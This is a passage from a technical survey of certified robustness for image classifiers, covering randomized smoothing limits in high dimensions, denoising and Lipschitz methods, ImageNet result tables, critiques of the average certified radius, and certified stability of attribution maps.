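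The geometry of Wu and colleagues' proof suggests that the number 5×10⁻⁷ is an allowance for the small part of a ball cut off by a flat boundary, although *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a margin between the estimated and the true probability, which would point to finite sampling. Wu and colleagues construct a classifier that returns A on a ball of radius L, except in a slice beyond a flat boundary. If that boundary is 5L/√d from the centre, it is five standard deviations out for points spread evenly over the ball's surface. In high dimensions it cuts off about 3×10⁻⁷ of them, which is within the allowance. Shifting the input by 5L/√d moves the centre of the noise to the boundary, so by symmetry at least half of the noise falls on the far side, where the classifier never returns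 A.

The constant seems to be part of the construction, but it acts much like a sampling limit. If p_A exceeds 1 − 5×10⁻⁷, no length L satisfies the definition and the theorem sets no limit. This happens in the ball example at σ = 0.00232, where the formula would allow a radius of only about 0.012 but the exact p_A certifies 0.14. The two results are compatible because that p_A is far above the threshold. Confirming a p_A above the threshold would take about 14 million unanimous samples at α = 0.001. The theorem's limit therefore applies to every certificate from 100,000 samples, but sampling already caps those certificates at 3.81σ, which is lower.

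### Does higher resolution make up for it?

Cohen and colleagues anticipated the objection that a fixed ℓ2 radius means less for a larger image, and replied that a larger image also tolerates more noise. At σ = 0.5, a 224 × 224 photograph is still recognisable, while a 56 × 56 version has lost much of its content. The larger image can therefore be smoothed with a higher σ, which allows a larger radius.

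The simplest case is an image enlarged by copying each pixel into a k × k block. A classifier can first average each block, which recovers the small image and divides the standard deviation of the noise by k. The large image with noise kσ therefore gives the same p_A as the small one with noise σ, and its certified radius is k times as large. Enlarging an image from 56 × 56 to 224 × 224 multiplies the radius by four.

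However, copying a perturbation of the small image into the blocks also multiplies its ℓ2 length by k, so the certificate rules out the same visible changes as before. The certified ℓ∞ radius, R/√d, is also unchanged, because R and √d both grow by a factor of k. The larger ℓ2 radius helps only against perturbations that do not grow with the image, such as a change to a fixed number of pixels.

This is consistent with the impossibility results. Blum and colleagues show that the noise variance must grow in proportion to d, and it does here, because both grow by a factor of k². This much noise hides a difference in a single pixel, so the scheme fails the accuracy condition in the theorem of Yang and colleagues. However, the classifier does not rely on that pixel.

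The reply holds when the added coordinates repeat information already in the others and the network learns to average them. It fails when each new coordinate adds information that the class depends on, such as fine texture that separates two species or the columns of a medical record. Photographs fall between these two cases.

Comparing datasets suggests that larger images do not bring the full benefit in practice. An ImageNet photograph has 49 times as many coordinates as a CIFAR-10 image, so if enlargement were the only difference, the radii would be seven times as large. With σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet images and 42% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 0.5. The comparison is rough because ImageNet has a hundred times as many classes, and the harder task may hide part of the gain.

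### Smoothing in fewer dimensions

If much of an image is redundant, one could remove the redundancy first and add noise to what remains. The survey *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) found much theory about the dimension problem but little work on solving it. Dimensionality reduction was one of the two remedies it described.

Projected smoothing, a method from 2023, keeps only the input's coordinates along k directions, chosen so that real images vary mostly along them, and smooths a classifier that works on those coordinates. If the directions are perpendicular and the certified radius in the k coordinates is R, the guarantee covers every perturbation whose component along the k directions is shorter than R. The component along the other d − k directions can have any length, because the classifier discards it. The certified region is therefore something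 like a cylinder rather than a ball.

The projection helps most against perturbations in random directions. With d = 3,072 and k = 300, a random perturbation has only about 31% of its length along the kept directions, so it could be about three times as long as R and still be covered by the guarantee. An attacker who knows the projection would put the whole perturbation along those directions, where the guarantee covers only lengths up to R.

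The projection also does not raise R by itself. Gaussian noise projected onto perpendicular directions is still Gaussian with the same σ, so smoothing after the projection gives exactly the same votes as ordinary smoothing of a base classifier that projects first. R can grow only if discarding the other directions makes the network better at classifying noisy images. The ℓ∞ guarantee may not improve either. Brightening a whole photograph by one level changes every coordinate equally, and if overall brightness is among the kept directions, as seems likely, the projection discards none of that change.

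Xia and colleagues credit projected smoothing with a larger guaranteed volume for the certified region, but volume is a poor guide to protection in high dimensions. In 3,072 dimensions, increasing a ball's radius by 10% multiplies its volume by about 10^127. A certified region's volume can therefore grow by many orders of magnitude because the region allows slightly larger perturbations, or because it extends far in directions that an attacker would not use.

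Xia and colleagues keep all the pixels but split them between two smaller images. In each 2 × 2 block, the pixels on one diagonal go to the first image and the other two go to the second. Each image has its own network, which classifies noisy copies of it. The smoothed classifier adds the two vote shares for each class and returns the class with the largest total. They call the method dual randomized smoothing, but it is unrelated to the 2025 method of the same name, which varies the noise level between inputs.

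With top-class probabilities p₁ and p₂ for the two halves, the certified radius is

R = (σ/√2)(Φ⁻¹(p₁) + Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

Suppose the attacker perturbs the two halves by lengths a and b. By the half-space formula, the winning class keeps shares of at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − a/σ) and Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₂) − b/σ). If a + b is below σ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) + Φ⁻¹(p₂)), these shares add up to more than 1, which guarantees the win. For a given a + b, the total length of the perturbation, √(a² + b²), is smallest when a and b are equal, which gives the factor 1/√2.

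If both halves have the same top-class probability p, the radius is √2σΦ⁻¹(p), about 41% larger than ordinary smoothing certifies at that probability. But each network receives only half of the pixels, which tends to lower p. For a linear classifier whose weights divide evenly between the halves, the two effects cancel and the radius is the same as with ordinary smoothing. The method certifies a larger radius only when a network does almost as well on half of the pixels as on all of them.

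Xia and colleagues describe the improved limit as shrinking in proportion to 1/√m + 1/√n, where m and n are the sizes of the two halves. With equal halves, this sum equals 2√2/√d. Their method improves the constant by a factor of √2, but the limit still shrinks in proportion to 1/√d.

The results below are for networks trained on Gaussian noise. Each figure is the better result from two noise levels, which are 0.25 and 0.5 for ordinary smoothing and 0.18 and 0.36 for the first set of split-image results.

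| Radius | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, split (0.18, 0.36) | ImageNet, ordinary | ImageNet, split (0.18, 0.36) | ImageNet, split (0.25, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.2% | 83.4% | 67.0% | 70.6% | 67.6% |
| 0.5 | 42.4% | 50.2% | 48.4% | 52.0% | 49.6% |
| 1.0 | 22.2% | 24.7% | 38.0% | 38.4% | 35.6% |
| 1.5 | 9.9% | 10.5% | 28.4% | 25.4% | 29.8% |
| 2.0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 21.0% |

Splitting helps at small radii, mainly because it reaches the same radius with less noise. The benefit mostly disappears by radius 1.0. The ImageNet figures come from only 500 images, so differences of one or two points mean little. The gap between 21.0% and 0% at radius 2.0 comes from the limit that sampling puts on the certified radius at σ = 0.5. Cohen and colleagues certified 19% at that radius by using σ = 1.0.

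Xia and colleagues report larger gains when a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise, cleans the images before classification. At radius 0.5, certified accuracy rose from 46.2% to 53.4% on ImageNet and by 10.1 points on CIFAR-10. For this experiment they recombined the two noisy halves before denoising, assuming that a perturbation aimed at the classifier hardly affects the denoiser. The proof does not allow this, because it requires each network's answer to depend only on its own half, and after joint denoising both answers depend on the whole image. The full perturbation, of length ‖δ‖, can then affect both votes, so the provable radius is only (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p₁) + Φ⁻¹(p₂)), which is smaller than the claimed radius by a factor of √2. The 53.4% would therefore apply at radius 0.35, where ordinary smoothing with the same denoiser certifies somewhere between 46.2% and 56.4%.

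## How far have later methods enlarged the radius?

In 2019, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet images at radius 0.5, and later methods certify slightly more at radius 1.0. Most of this progress came from making the vote more one-sided at a given noise level, first through better training and then through denoising. Researchers have also tried choosing a noise level for each input, and certifying a larger radius for the same classifier by measuring more than p_A. Others have built networks that need no noise, but these still certify far fewer ImageNet images.

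### Training against attacks on the vote

Cohen and colleagues trained their base classifiers on images with only random noise added. Salman and colleagues added adversarial training, using an attack designed for smoothed classifiers. For each training image, they searched for a small perturbation that lowered the average probability of the correct class across several noisy copies. They then trained the network on noisy copies of the perturbed image.

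The attack targets the average probability because the average loss is a poor guide to the vote. Suppose the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on each of ten noisy copies. Lowering that probability to 0.0001 on one copy raises the average loss almost tenfold, from 0.11 to 1.02, yet nine of the ten votes are still correct. The average probability falls only from 0.90 to 0.81, so to reduce it much further the attack must also lower the probability on other copies.

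Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, compare the two kinds of training on ImageNet. These are their figures for σ = 1.0:

| Radius | Random noise only | With adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43.6% | 40.3% |
| 1.0 | 32.6% | 34.0% |
| 2.0 | 19.4% | 26.9% |
| 3.0 | 12.2% | 19.7% |

Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by about three points and raises certified accuracy by 7.5 points at radii 2.0 and 3.0. Later training methods penalise disagreement between noisy copies of an input, or average the scores of several networks so that the scores vary less under noise. These methods improve on the results of adversarial training by about four points at most.

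### Removing the noise before classifying

Denoised smoothing builds the base classifier from two networks. The first removes the noise from each noisy copy, and the second, an ordinary classifier, labels the cleaned image. The radius theorem holds for any base classifier, so it applies to the combined networks without a new proof. A 2020 version used denoisers trained for this purpose and certified only 33% of ImageNet images at radius 0.5.

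In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues used a public diffusion model instead. A diffusion model is trained on mixtures √a·x + √(1 − a)·noise, where x is a clean image and a falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise increases. Dividing such a mixture by √a gives x plus Gaussian noise with variance (1 − a)/a. To smooth at noise level σ, they therefore picked the training step at which (1 − a)/a = σ², scaled the noisy image by √a, and ran the model once.

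Combining a 552-million-parameter diffusion model with a 305-million-parameter classifier, without retraining either, certified 71.1% of ImageNet images at radius 0.5, up from the previous best of 57%. Clean accuracy at σ = 0.25 was 82.8%, compared with 67% for Cohen and colleagues.

A diffusion model normally generates an image in many small steps, but one step gave better results here. Each extra step adds fresh noise, and the model then fills in realistic-looking details that may not match the original. After one step, the image is blurry but mostly faithful. Training on many noise levels also helps. On CIFAR-10 images with σ = 0.5, accuracy was 60.1% with a denoiser trained only at that level and 72.3% with one trained on the full range of noise.

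The advantage nearly disappears at radius 3.0, where Carlini and colleagues certified 13.1% of images, compared with 12% in 2019. They suspect that under heavy noise the diffusion model adds features of the wrong class. Denoising in multiple steps without adding fresh noise may reduce this problem. At σ = 1.0, it raised one CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on denoised images from 35.8% to 53.8%, but a stronger classifier's only from 50.8% to 54.0%. It also required running the diffusion model 35 times for each noisy copy.

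Some of the improvement may also come from extra data, because the classifiers had been pretrained on larger image collections. On CIFAR-10, the extra data made little difference. A network trained only on CIFAR-10 and fine-tuned on denoised images reached a certified accuracy of 63.8% at radius 0.5 and 36.4% at radius 1.0, compared with 65.5% and 35.5% for a pretrained and fine-tuned network. Carlini and colleagues did not report this comparison for ImageNet.

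### One network for both jobs

Running a large diffusion model on every noisy copy is slow. In *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) train a single network to classify noisy images directly. They first pretrain it without labels. The network learns to give the same internal representation to two versions of an image that have the same noise pattern at slightly different strengths, while keeping the representations of different images apart. Linking neighbouring noise strengths gradually ties very noisy images to clean ones. They then fine-tune the network with class labels. Lei and colleagues report that the network was difficult to train on noisy images without pretraining.

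They report that the method improves on diffusion denoising by 5.3 points on average on ImageNet, and by up to 11.6 at larger radii. The paper's detailed results are somewhat different, with their largest model beating their re-run of the denoising method by 7.5 points on average over radii from 0 to 2.5, and by 12.0 at most. However, the re-run used a weaker classifier, with 81.35% accuracy on clean images compared with 88.6% for the one Carlini and colleagues used.

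| Radius | Lei and colleagues, largest model | Denoising, re-run by Lei and colleagues | Denoising, original result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64.0% | 61.0% | 71.1% |
| 1.0 | 51.2% | 41.4% | 54.3% |
| 1.5 | 40.0% | 28.0% | 38.1% |
| 2.0 | 32.6% | 21.2% | 29.5% |

The new model does worse than the original result at radius 0.5 and about the same from 1.0 to 2.0, given that the test sets had only 500 and 1,000 images. The gain in speed is clearer. A smaller version of the model certifies an image with 10,000 samples in 6 seconds, compared with 3 minutes and 52 seconds for the re-run of the denoising method. It also certifies more images than the re-run at every radius.

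### A noise level for each input

The σ that gives the largest certified radius varies widely between images, but choosing σ separately for each image would break the guarantee. The theorem compares noisy copies of x and x + δ at the same σ. If σ depends on the input, an attacker who changes the input may also change σ, and the proof does not cover the vote at a different noise level.

In the earlier example on a line, the base classifier returns A between −1 and 1 and B elsewhere. A rule might pick σ = 0.25 for the input 0 and σ = 1.5 for the input 0.1. At 0 the vote is almost unanimous for A, and the formula gives a radius of 0.96. But at 0.1 the heavier noise makes B win, so the stated radius is nearly ten times too large.

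*Dual Randomized Smoothing* restores the guarantee by certifying the choice of σ as well. It works in three steps:

1. A first network, the estimator, looks at many noisy copies of the input and votes on which of a few candidate noise levels to use. The usual procedure gives a radius within which this choice cannot change.
2. The classifier votes on the label at the chosen noise level, which gives a second radius.
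3. The smaller of the two radii is the certificate.

Every input within that distance gets the same σ, so the ordinary theorem applies to all of them. Each vote uses half of the allowed failure probability α, so the chance that either certificate is wrong is at most α. Splitting α lowers the sampling cap only slightly, from 3.20σ to 3.17σ with 10,000 samples and α = 0.001.

The estimator's noise is fixed and at least as strong as the strongest candidate, since its sampling cap would otherwise limit the final radius. It therefore receives only very noisy images, but on ImageNet it chooses between just two noise levels, 0.5 and 1.0, which should be easier than choosing between 1,000 classes. Its training labels come from certifying each training image at every candidate level and comparing the radii. The training penalises a mistake less when the radii are close, because getting a radius of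 0.3 instead of 0.4 hardly matters, while getting 0 instead of 1.6 loses the whole certificate.

The main competing method, Multiscale (2024), tries the noise levels from largest to smallest and keeps the first at which it can certify the input, so it often uses more noise than is best for that input. The table shows certified accuracy on ImageNet. Its fixed-noise classifiers are built from the networks of Carlini and colleagues.

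| Radius | Fixed σ = 0.5 | Fixed σ = 1.0 | Multiscale | Dual Randomized Smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74.4% | 56.0% | 75.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.5 | 64.4% | 47.8% | 55.8% | 60.6% |
| 1.0 | 52.4% | 37.4% | 41.0% | 48.0% |
| 1.5 | 34.8% | 29.4% | 30.8% | 33.6% |
| 2.0 | 0% | 24.0% | 25.2% | 17.0% |

The advertised gains of 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% at radii 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 are relative to Multiscale and equal 4.8, 7.0 and 2.8 percentage points. At radius 2.0, the method is 8.2 points worse than Multiscale. On CIFAR-10, the relative gains of 15.6%, 20.0% and 15.7% at radii 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0 equal 6.1, 5.7 and 3.4 points.

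At every radius, one of the two fixed noise levels beats the dual method, even though only the dual method's classifier was fine-tuned. A fixed σ is therefore still the better choice for someone who cares about a single radius. The dual method's per-input noise helps those who need one system for several radii. Compared with a fixed σ of 1.0, it gains almost 13 points at radius 0.5 and loses 7 at radius 2.0. Certification takes about 60% longer, at 22.6 seconds per input instead of 14.1.

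### Measuring more than one vote share

Cohen's radius is the largest that can be proved from σ, p_A and p_B alone, so a larger certificate for the same classifier requires another measurement that rules out the worst case consistent with those three values.

The simplest way to enlarge the radius is to include p_B, which most work leaves out. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out that the formula with both shares helps most at high noise levels, where the votes spread over many classes. In the example on a line, suppose the noisy copies outside the interval split evenly between nine other classes. At σ = 2, class A gets 38% of the vote at the input 0 and each rival gets about 7%. The formula with p_A alone gives no certificate here, but using both shares gives a certified radius of 1.19. The drawback is that the procedure must bound two probabilities instead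 of one from the same samples.

Measuring the vote under a second noise distribution can rule out the worst-case classifier that limits the certified radius. In an example with two classes, class A gets 68.3% of the vote at 0 when σ = 1.0. The worst classifier with that share returns A everywhere to the left of 0.48, which limits the certified radius to 0.48. With σ = 0.5, that classifier would give A 83% of the vote, but the real one gives it 95%. The real classifier therefore can't be the worst-case one, and the limit of 0.48 no longer applies.

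In this example, the two measurements determine the classifier completely. Among all regions that hold 68.3% of the wider noise, only the interval from −1 to 1 holds as much as 95% of the narrower noise, by the same exchange argument that proves the radius theorem. The certified radius therefore rises from 0.48 to the true value of 0.93. The argument also works for the ball in 150,528 dimensions. At σ = 0.00255, two exactly known vote shares would raise the certified radius from 0.014 to the true 0.14.

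In practice, vote shares are estimated from samples, so many regions remain possible and the gain is smaller. *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* searches numerically for the worst classifier that fits both measurements, allowing for sampling error. It proves that the certified ℓ2 radius can grow in proportion to √d under an assumption about how the base classifier behaves near the input.

Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing*, prove more generally that probing the boundary between classes with enough different noise distributions can approximate the best possible certificate for a given classifier as closely as desired. They argue that ordinary certificates ignore the boundary's curvature and therefore lose more of the radius as the dimension grows. The known limits on smoothing in high dimensions would then come largely from how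 researchers compute the certificate, rather than from smoothing itself. But using more distributions requires more samples and makes the worst case harder to find. Sun and colleagues still describe Cohen's procedure as the most widely used.

### Networks that need no noise

Smoothing averages any network's output over noise, which limits how fast the output can change with the input. A Lipschitz-constrained network is built with such a limit. For this kind of network, dividing the top class's lead over a rival by the fastest rate at which that lead can shrink gives a distance within which the rival cannot overtake it. The certified radius is the smallest such distance over all rivals, and computing it takes only one run of the network.

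A network's Lipschitz constant is at most the product of its layers' constants, but this bound is often far too high. For 32 layers with a constant of 1.2 each, the product is about 340. *LipNeXt* therefore builds its network from steps whose constant is 1. Most of them are orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. Image networks also have to combine neighbouring pixels, usually by convolution, which takes weighted sums over small patches. *LipNeXt* proves that a convolution on a single channel, with edges that wrap around, preserves all distances only if it shifts the image, possibly with a change of sign. So the network shifts some of its channels by one pixel and uses the matrices for mixing.

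Ordinary training steps would make the matrices lose their orthogonality, so the method updates each matrix by a small rotation instead. It approximates this rotation with a few terms of a series and resets each matrix to the nearest orthogonal one after every pass through the data. Training this way takes little enough computation to allow networks with one to two billion parameters, whereas earlier Lipschitz networks for ImageNet had fewer than 100 million.

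At radius 1.0, the two-billion-parameter Lipschitz network certifies 22.4% of ImageNet images, up from 14.2% for an earlier Lipschitz network. Smoothing certified 37% at that radius in 2019 and now certifies more than 50%. A second network, trained for a radius of 0.14, certifies 41.2% at that radius. Carlini and colleagues certify 71.1% at radius 0.5 with smoothing, so they certify at least 71.1% at 0.14.

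The gap is smaller on CIFAR-10. With extra training images from a diffusion model, *LipNeXt* reaches 92.7% clean accuracy and 55.8% certified accuracy at radius 0.42. The best denoising result from Carlini and colleagues is 91.2% clean accuracy and 65.5% certified accuracy at the larger radius of 0.5.

Lipschitz certificates have no failure probability, and the number of samples doesn't cap their radius. They also apply to the deployed network rather than to an ideal majority vote over noisy inputs. *LipNeXt* argues that even a 0.1% failure rate makes smoothing unsuitable for security-critical uses, and that reducing it takes many more samples. The second claim seems exaggerated. When all 100,000 samples agree, lowering the failure rate α from 0.1% to 0.0001% reduces the radius only from 3.81σ to 3.64σ. A stronger argument for Lipschitz networks is that smoothing takes tens of thousands of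 runs per image.

However, these networks have to be built and trained this way from the start, while smoothing works with existing models. Increasing their size alone also seems unlikely to close the gap with smoothing on ImageNet soon, which is about 30 points. Going from one to two billion parameters added 1.3 points at radius 1.0 and doubled the training time.

### ImageNet results from 2019 to 2026

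The table gives certified accuracy at five ℓ2 radii. ResNet-50 is a standard image network with about 26 million parameters. The ensemble comes from *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (Horváth and colleagues, 2021). A dash means no figure is available.

| Method | Year | Base model | Extra data | σ | Samples | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
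| Cohen and colleagues | 2019 | ResNet-50 | no | best of 0.25, 0.5, 1.0 | 100,000 | 49% | 37% | 29% | 19% | 12% |
| Salman and colleagues | 2019 | ResNet-50 | no | best of 0.25, 0.5, 1.0 | 100,000 | 56% | 43% | 37% | 27% | 20% |
| Horváth and colleagues | 2021 | several ResNet-50s | no | best of 0.25, 0.5, 1.0 | 100,000 | 57.0% | 44.6% | 38.4% | 28.6% | 21.2% |
| Carlini and colleagues | 2022 | diffusion model and classifier, 857 million parameters | yes | best of 0.25, 0.5, 1.0 | 10,000 | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
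| Lei and colleagues | 2025 | one transformer network, 177 million parameters | no | best of 0.25, 0.5, 1.0 | 100,000 | 64.0% | 51.2% | 40.0% | 32.6% | – |
| *Dual Randomized Smoothing* | 2026 | as Carlini and colleagues, fine-tuned, plus an estimator | yes | 0.5 or 1.0 for each input | 10,000 | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% | – |
| *LipNeXt* | 2026 | Lipschitz network, 2 billion parameters | no | none | none | – | 22.4% | – | – | – |

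The table's rows are only partly comparable. Each row marked "best of" combines results from more than one classifier, while *Dual Randomized Smoothing* achieves all its figures with one system. Carlini and colleagues tested 1,000 images, while the teams led by Cohen and Lei each tested 500, so differences of three or four points mean little. The table also leaves out many methods and does not show which is currently best.

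The number of samples matters most at the largest radii. To certify radius 3.0 at σ = 1.0, at most 3 of 10,000 votes (0.03%) can disagree, compared with about 100 of 100,000 (0.1%). The smaller sample therefore puts Carlini and colleagues at a disadvantage. The effect is probably small, because when Lei and colleagues increased the samples tenfold for one of their models, its certified accuracy rose by at most one point at any radius up to 2.5. Most of the shortfall at radius 3.0 probably comes from the denoising.

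The highest certified accuracy at radius 3.0 in the comparison by Carlini and colleagues is 23.4%. It comes from another ensemble method, in *On the Certified Robustness for Ensemble Models and Beyond* (2021), which used no diffusion model or extra data. Since 2019, the best result has risen by 22 percentage points at radius 0.5 and by 11 at radius 3.0.

Progress looks more even when measured by radius instead of accuracy. Cohen and colleagues certified 37% accuracy at radius 1.0 and 19% at radius 2.0. Later methods reach those accuracies at radii of about 1.7 and beyond 3.0, respectively. But certified accuracy still falls steeply as the radius grows, and the best figure at radius 3.0 is a third of the best at 0.5.

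### Average certified radius

Many papers reduce this curve to one number, the average certified radius, which counts misclassified images as zero. Sun and colleagues examined ten papers from 2020 to 2024 that adapted the base model and claimed a state-of-the-art result. Seven based the claim on this average alone and did not improve certified accuracy at every radius.

A small increase in p_A raises the average certified radius much more when the image is already easy. Raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 0.76σ to an image's radius, as much as raising it from below one half to 0.78. Near the sampling cap for 100,000 samples, a small increase in p_A adds over a thousand times as much radius as the same increase just above one half, and an increase that stays below one half adds nothing. Given enough samples, a classifier that ignores its input and always returns the same class can get an arbitrarily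 large average, because images of that class have an unlimited radius.

The ranking of two classifiers can depend on the number of samples. Sun and colleagues give an example with two equally common classes and σ = 1. One classifier always returns the same class, and the other has a p_A of 0.9 for the correct class on every image.

| Samples | Average radius, constant answer | Average radius, p_A = 0.9 everywhere |
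|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The lead changes twice, and beyond 200 samples the useless classifier stays ahead.

Training methods show the same bias in practice. The next table gives CIFAR-10 results at σ = 0.5. CAT-RS is a 2023 method that trains differently on easy and hard images.

| Training | Average radius | Certified at 0 | At 0.5 | At 1.0 | At 1.5 |
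|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise only | 0.562 | 68.7% | 45.7% | 23.7% | 9.4% |
| Salman and colleagues | 0.684 | 65.3% | 49.9% | 33.7% | 19.5% |
| CAT-RS | 0.757 | 62.3% | 50.5% | 38.5% | 27.1% |
| Sun and colleagues | 0.760 | 59.3% | 49.6% | 38.9% | 29.0% |

As the average certified radius rises, the network classifies fewer images correctly. Sun and colleagues found that the newer methods lower p_A on hard images compared with plain noise training. They also found that easy images affected the network's parameters less than half as strongly as hard ones during plain noise training, but more than four times as strongly with CAT-RS.

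The last row shows their own training recipe, designed to exploit the average. It discards training images that still have a low p_A after a warm-up period, shows the network the most robust images more often, and replaces random noise with nearby noise of the same length that makes the network misclassify the image. This gave the highest average on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, it achieved 85% to 97% of the best earlier methods' improvement over plain noise training.

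Sun and colleagues warn that a face recognition system with a high average could consistently fail on some difficult faces. They also acknowledge real progress at large radii, and the table supports this: the share of images certified at radius 1.5 has tripled. Discarding hard images does not always reduce clean accuracy much. At σ = 0.5, doing so without the other two changes lowered it only from 68.7% to 68.4% and raised certified accuracy at every positive radius tested. At σ = 1.0, clean accuracy fell by 4.7 points.

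They recommend that researchers report the best certified accuracy at each radius, or the full distribution of p_A across test images. If, for every threshold from 0.5 to 1, one model has at least as many images with p_A above that threshold as another model does, it is at least as good whatever the number of samples.

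## How does smoothing certify that an attribution map stays the same?

The certificates so far cover a classifier's prediction. Smoothing can also certify an explanation of that prediction, such as an attribution map, which scores how much each pixel mattered. People usually view the map as a heat map over the image. A doctor might use one to see which part of a scan led a network to label it malignant. A map is harder to protect than a label because it contains thousands of scores, and changing only some of them may mislead the doctor.

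### Redrawing the map without changing the label

The simplest attribution map, the gradient map, scores each pixel by how fast the winning class's score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter or darker. A popular variant, integrated gradients, adds up these rates along a path from a blank reference image to the photograph.

*Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017) showed that an imperceptible change to a photograph can substantially change its attribution map while the predicted label stays the same. The attack takes up to 300 small steps, each in the direction that most changes the map, and keeps every pixel value within 8 brightness levels of the original. In one example, the network kept labelling a photograph "trailer truck" while the attack moved the highlighted area from the truck to a cloud above it.

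The maps are sensitive even to random changes in the image. Ghorbani and colleagues randomly raised or lowered every pixel by 8 levels in 512 ImageNet photographs. With each of the three map-making methods they tested, fewer than 300 of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000 on average. A viewer would notice less change than this figure suggests. Random changes mostly left the map's overall shape intact, while the attacks did far more visible damage.

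A toy network shows how a map can change so abruptly. Suppose the winning class's score is the larger of two pixel values, x₁ and x₂. At (0.50, 0.49), only x₁ affects the score, so the gradient map gives all the importance to the first pixel, while at (0.49, 0.50) it gives all the importance to the second. The two inputs have the same score and differ by about 2.5 brightness levels per pixel. Real networks contain many thousands of points where the gradient switches like this, so a small change to the input can cross many of them at once.

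The gradient map is correct at both inputs in this example. Ghorbani and colleagues point out that in real networks, too, the map accurately shows which pixels the network is sensitive to, and it changes because that sensitivity changes.

Making the label robust does not make the attribution map robust. Ghorbani and colleagues found that the direction that most changes the map is often nearly perpendicular to the one that most changes the prediction. Levine and colleagues attacked the maps of two MNIST networks and measured the overlap between the top quarter of pixels before and after the attack. It was 57.3% for an ordinary network and 58.5% for one trained to resist attacks on its label. Training against attacks on the map itself raised the overlap above 80%, but gave no guarantee.

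### Averaging the map over noise

SmoothGrad, introduced in 2017 to produce cleaner-looking maps, averages the gradient maps of many noisy copies of a photograph. Levine and colleagues used the same averaging to prove that a map is stable.

In the toy network, noise with σ = 0.1 makes x₁ the larger value in 53% of the noisy copies of the first input and 47% of those of the second. The averaged scores therefore move from (0.53, 0.47) to (0.47, 0.53), whereas the plain map jumps from (1, 0) to (0, 1). Averaging removes the jump, but the two pixels still swap ranks, so a guarantee about ranks requires a clear gap between the averaged scores.

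The condition for averaged scores that follows from the slope form of the radius theorem gives the size of that gap. Under a perturbation of ℓ2 length ρ, a pixel with averaged score z stays ahead of every pixel whose averaged score is at most

L(z) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(z) − 2ρ/σ).

The table shows how quickly the guarantee weakens.

| Perturbation length ρ | A score of 0.99 beats scores up to | A score of 0.90 beats scores up to | A score of 0.50 beats scores up to |
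|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25σ | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.31 |
| 0.5σ | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.16 |
| σ | 0.63 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| 1.5σ | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.001 |

When 2ρ/σ = 1, a pixel that scores 0.90 is guaranteed to stay ranked above only those pixels that score below 0.61. When 2ρ/σ = 2, the threshold falls to 0.24, and most maps have few pairs of pixels with scores that far apart.

### How many of the top pixels survive

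Viewers mostly look at the brightest part of a map, so Levine and colleagues certify how many of the K highest-scoring pixels must stay in the top K. If L of the i-th highest score is at least as large as the (2K − i)-th highest score, at least i of the top K pixels stay in the top K under every perturbation of length up to ρ.

For example, suppose K is 10, the 7th highest score is 0.90, and the 13th is 0.55. At ρ = 0.5σ, L(0.90) is 0.61, which exceeds 0.55, so at least seven of the top ten pixels stay in the top ten. At ρ = 0.75σ, L(0.90) is 0.41, so the test fails. The next test compares the 6th score with the 14th and would certify six pixels if it passed.

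If only six of the original top ten pixels stayed in the top ten, four pixels from outside it would have taken the other places. Only three pixels originally ranked 11th to 13th, so at least one of those four must have started at 14th or lower. The test guarantees that each of the original top seven stays ahead of that pixel, so all seven must also be in the new top ten. This contradicts the assumption that only six stayed.

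(The published test is slightly stricter than this proof requires. To certify all K pixels, it would need L of the K-th score to be at least the K-th score itself, which is impossible for any score strictly between 0 and 1. Comparing the i-th score with the (2K − i + 1)-th is enough and removes the problem.)

### Why plain SmoothGrad gave no useful guarantee

When Levine and colleagues applied this test to SmoothGrad on ImageNet, the guarantees were vacuous, meaning too weak to say anything useful. One cause was sampling error. The averaged scores come from a finite number n of noisy copies, and the guarantee has to allow for an error in every one of the d scores at once. With failure probability α, each score can be off by up to

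c = √(ln(2d/α)/(2n)).

An ImageNet photograph has d = 150,528 scores. With α = 0.05 and the 50 samples that the SmoothGrad paper recommends, c is 0.395. The test subtracts c from the higher score and adds it to the lower one, so two pixels need a gap of at least 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1, even for a tiny perturbation. With 8,192 samples, c falls to 0.031. At ρ = 0.5σ, a score of 0.90 is then guaranteed to stay above scores up to 0.52, compared with 0.61 if the averages were exact.

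Image size has little effect on the error, because d appears only inside a logarithm. With 50 samples, the error for a single score would be 0.19, and covering all 150,528 scores only about doubles it.

Even with 8,192 samples, the guarantees for SmoothGrad stayed vacuous, probably because most of the scores are so close together. Levine and colleagues scale each map so that its largest score is 1, and a few very large gradients then push almost all the other scores close to 0. Two pixels with averaged scores of 0.05 and 0.02 may differ consistently, but the gap between them is only 0.03, and the required gap is at least 0.06.

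### Turning scores into zeros and ones

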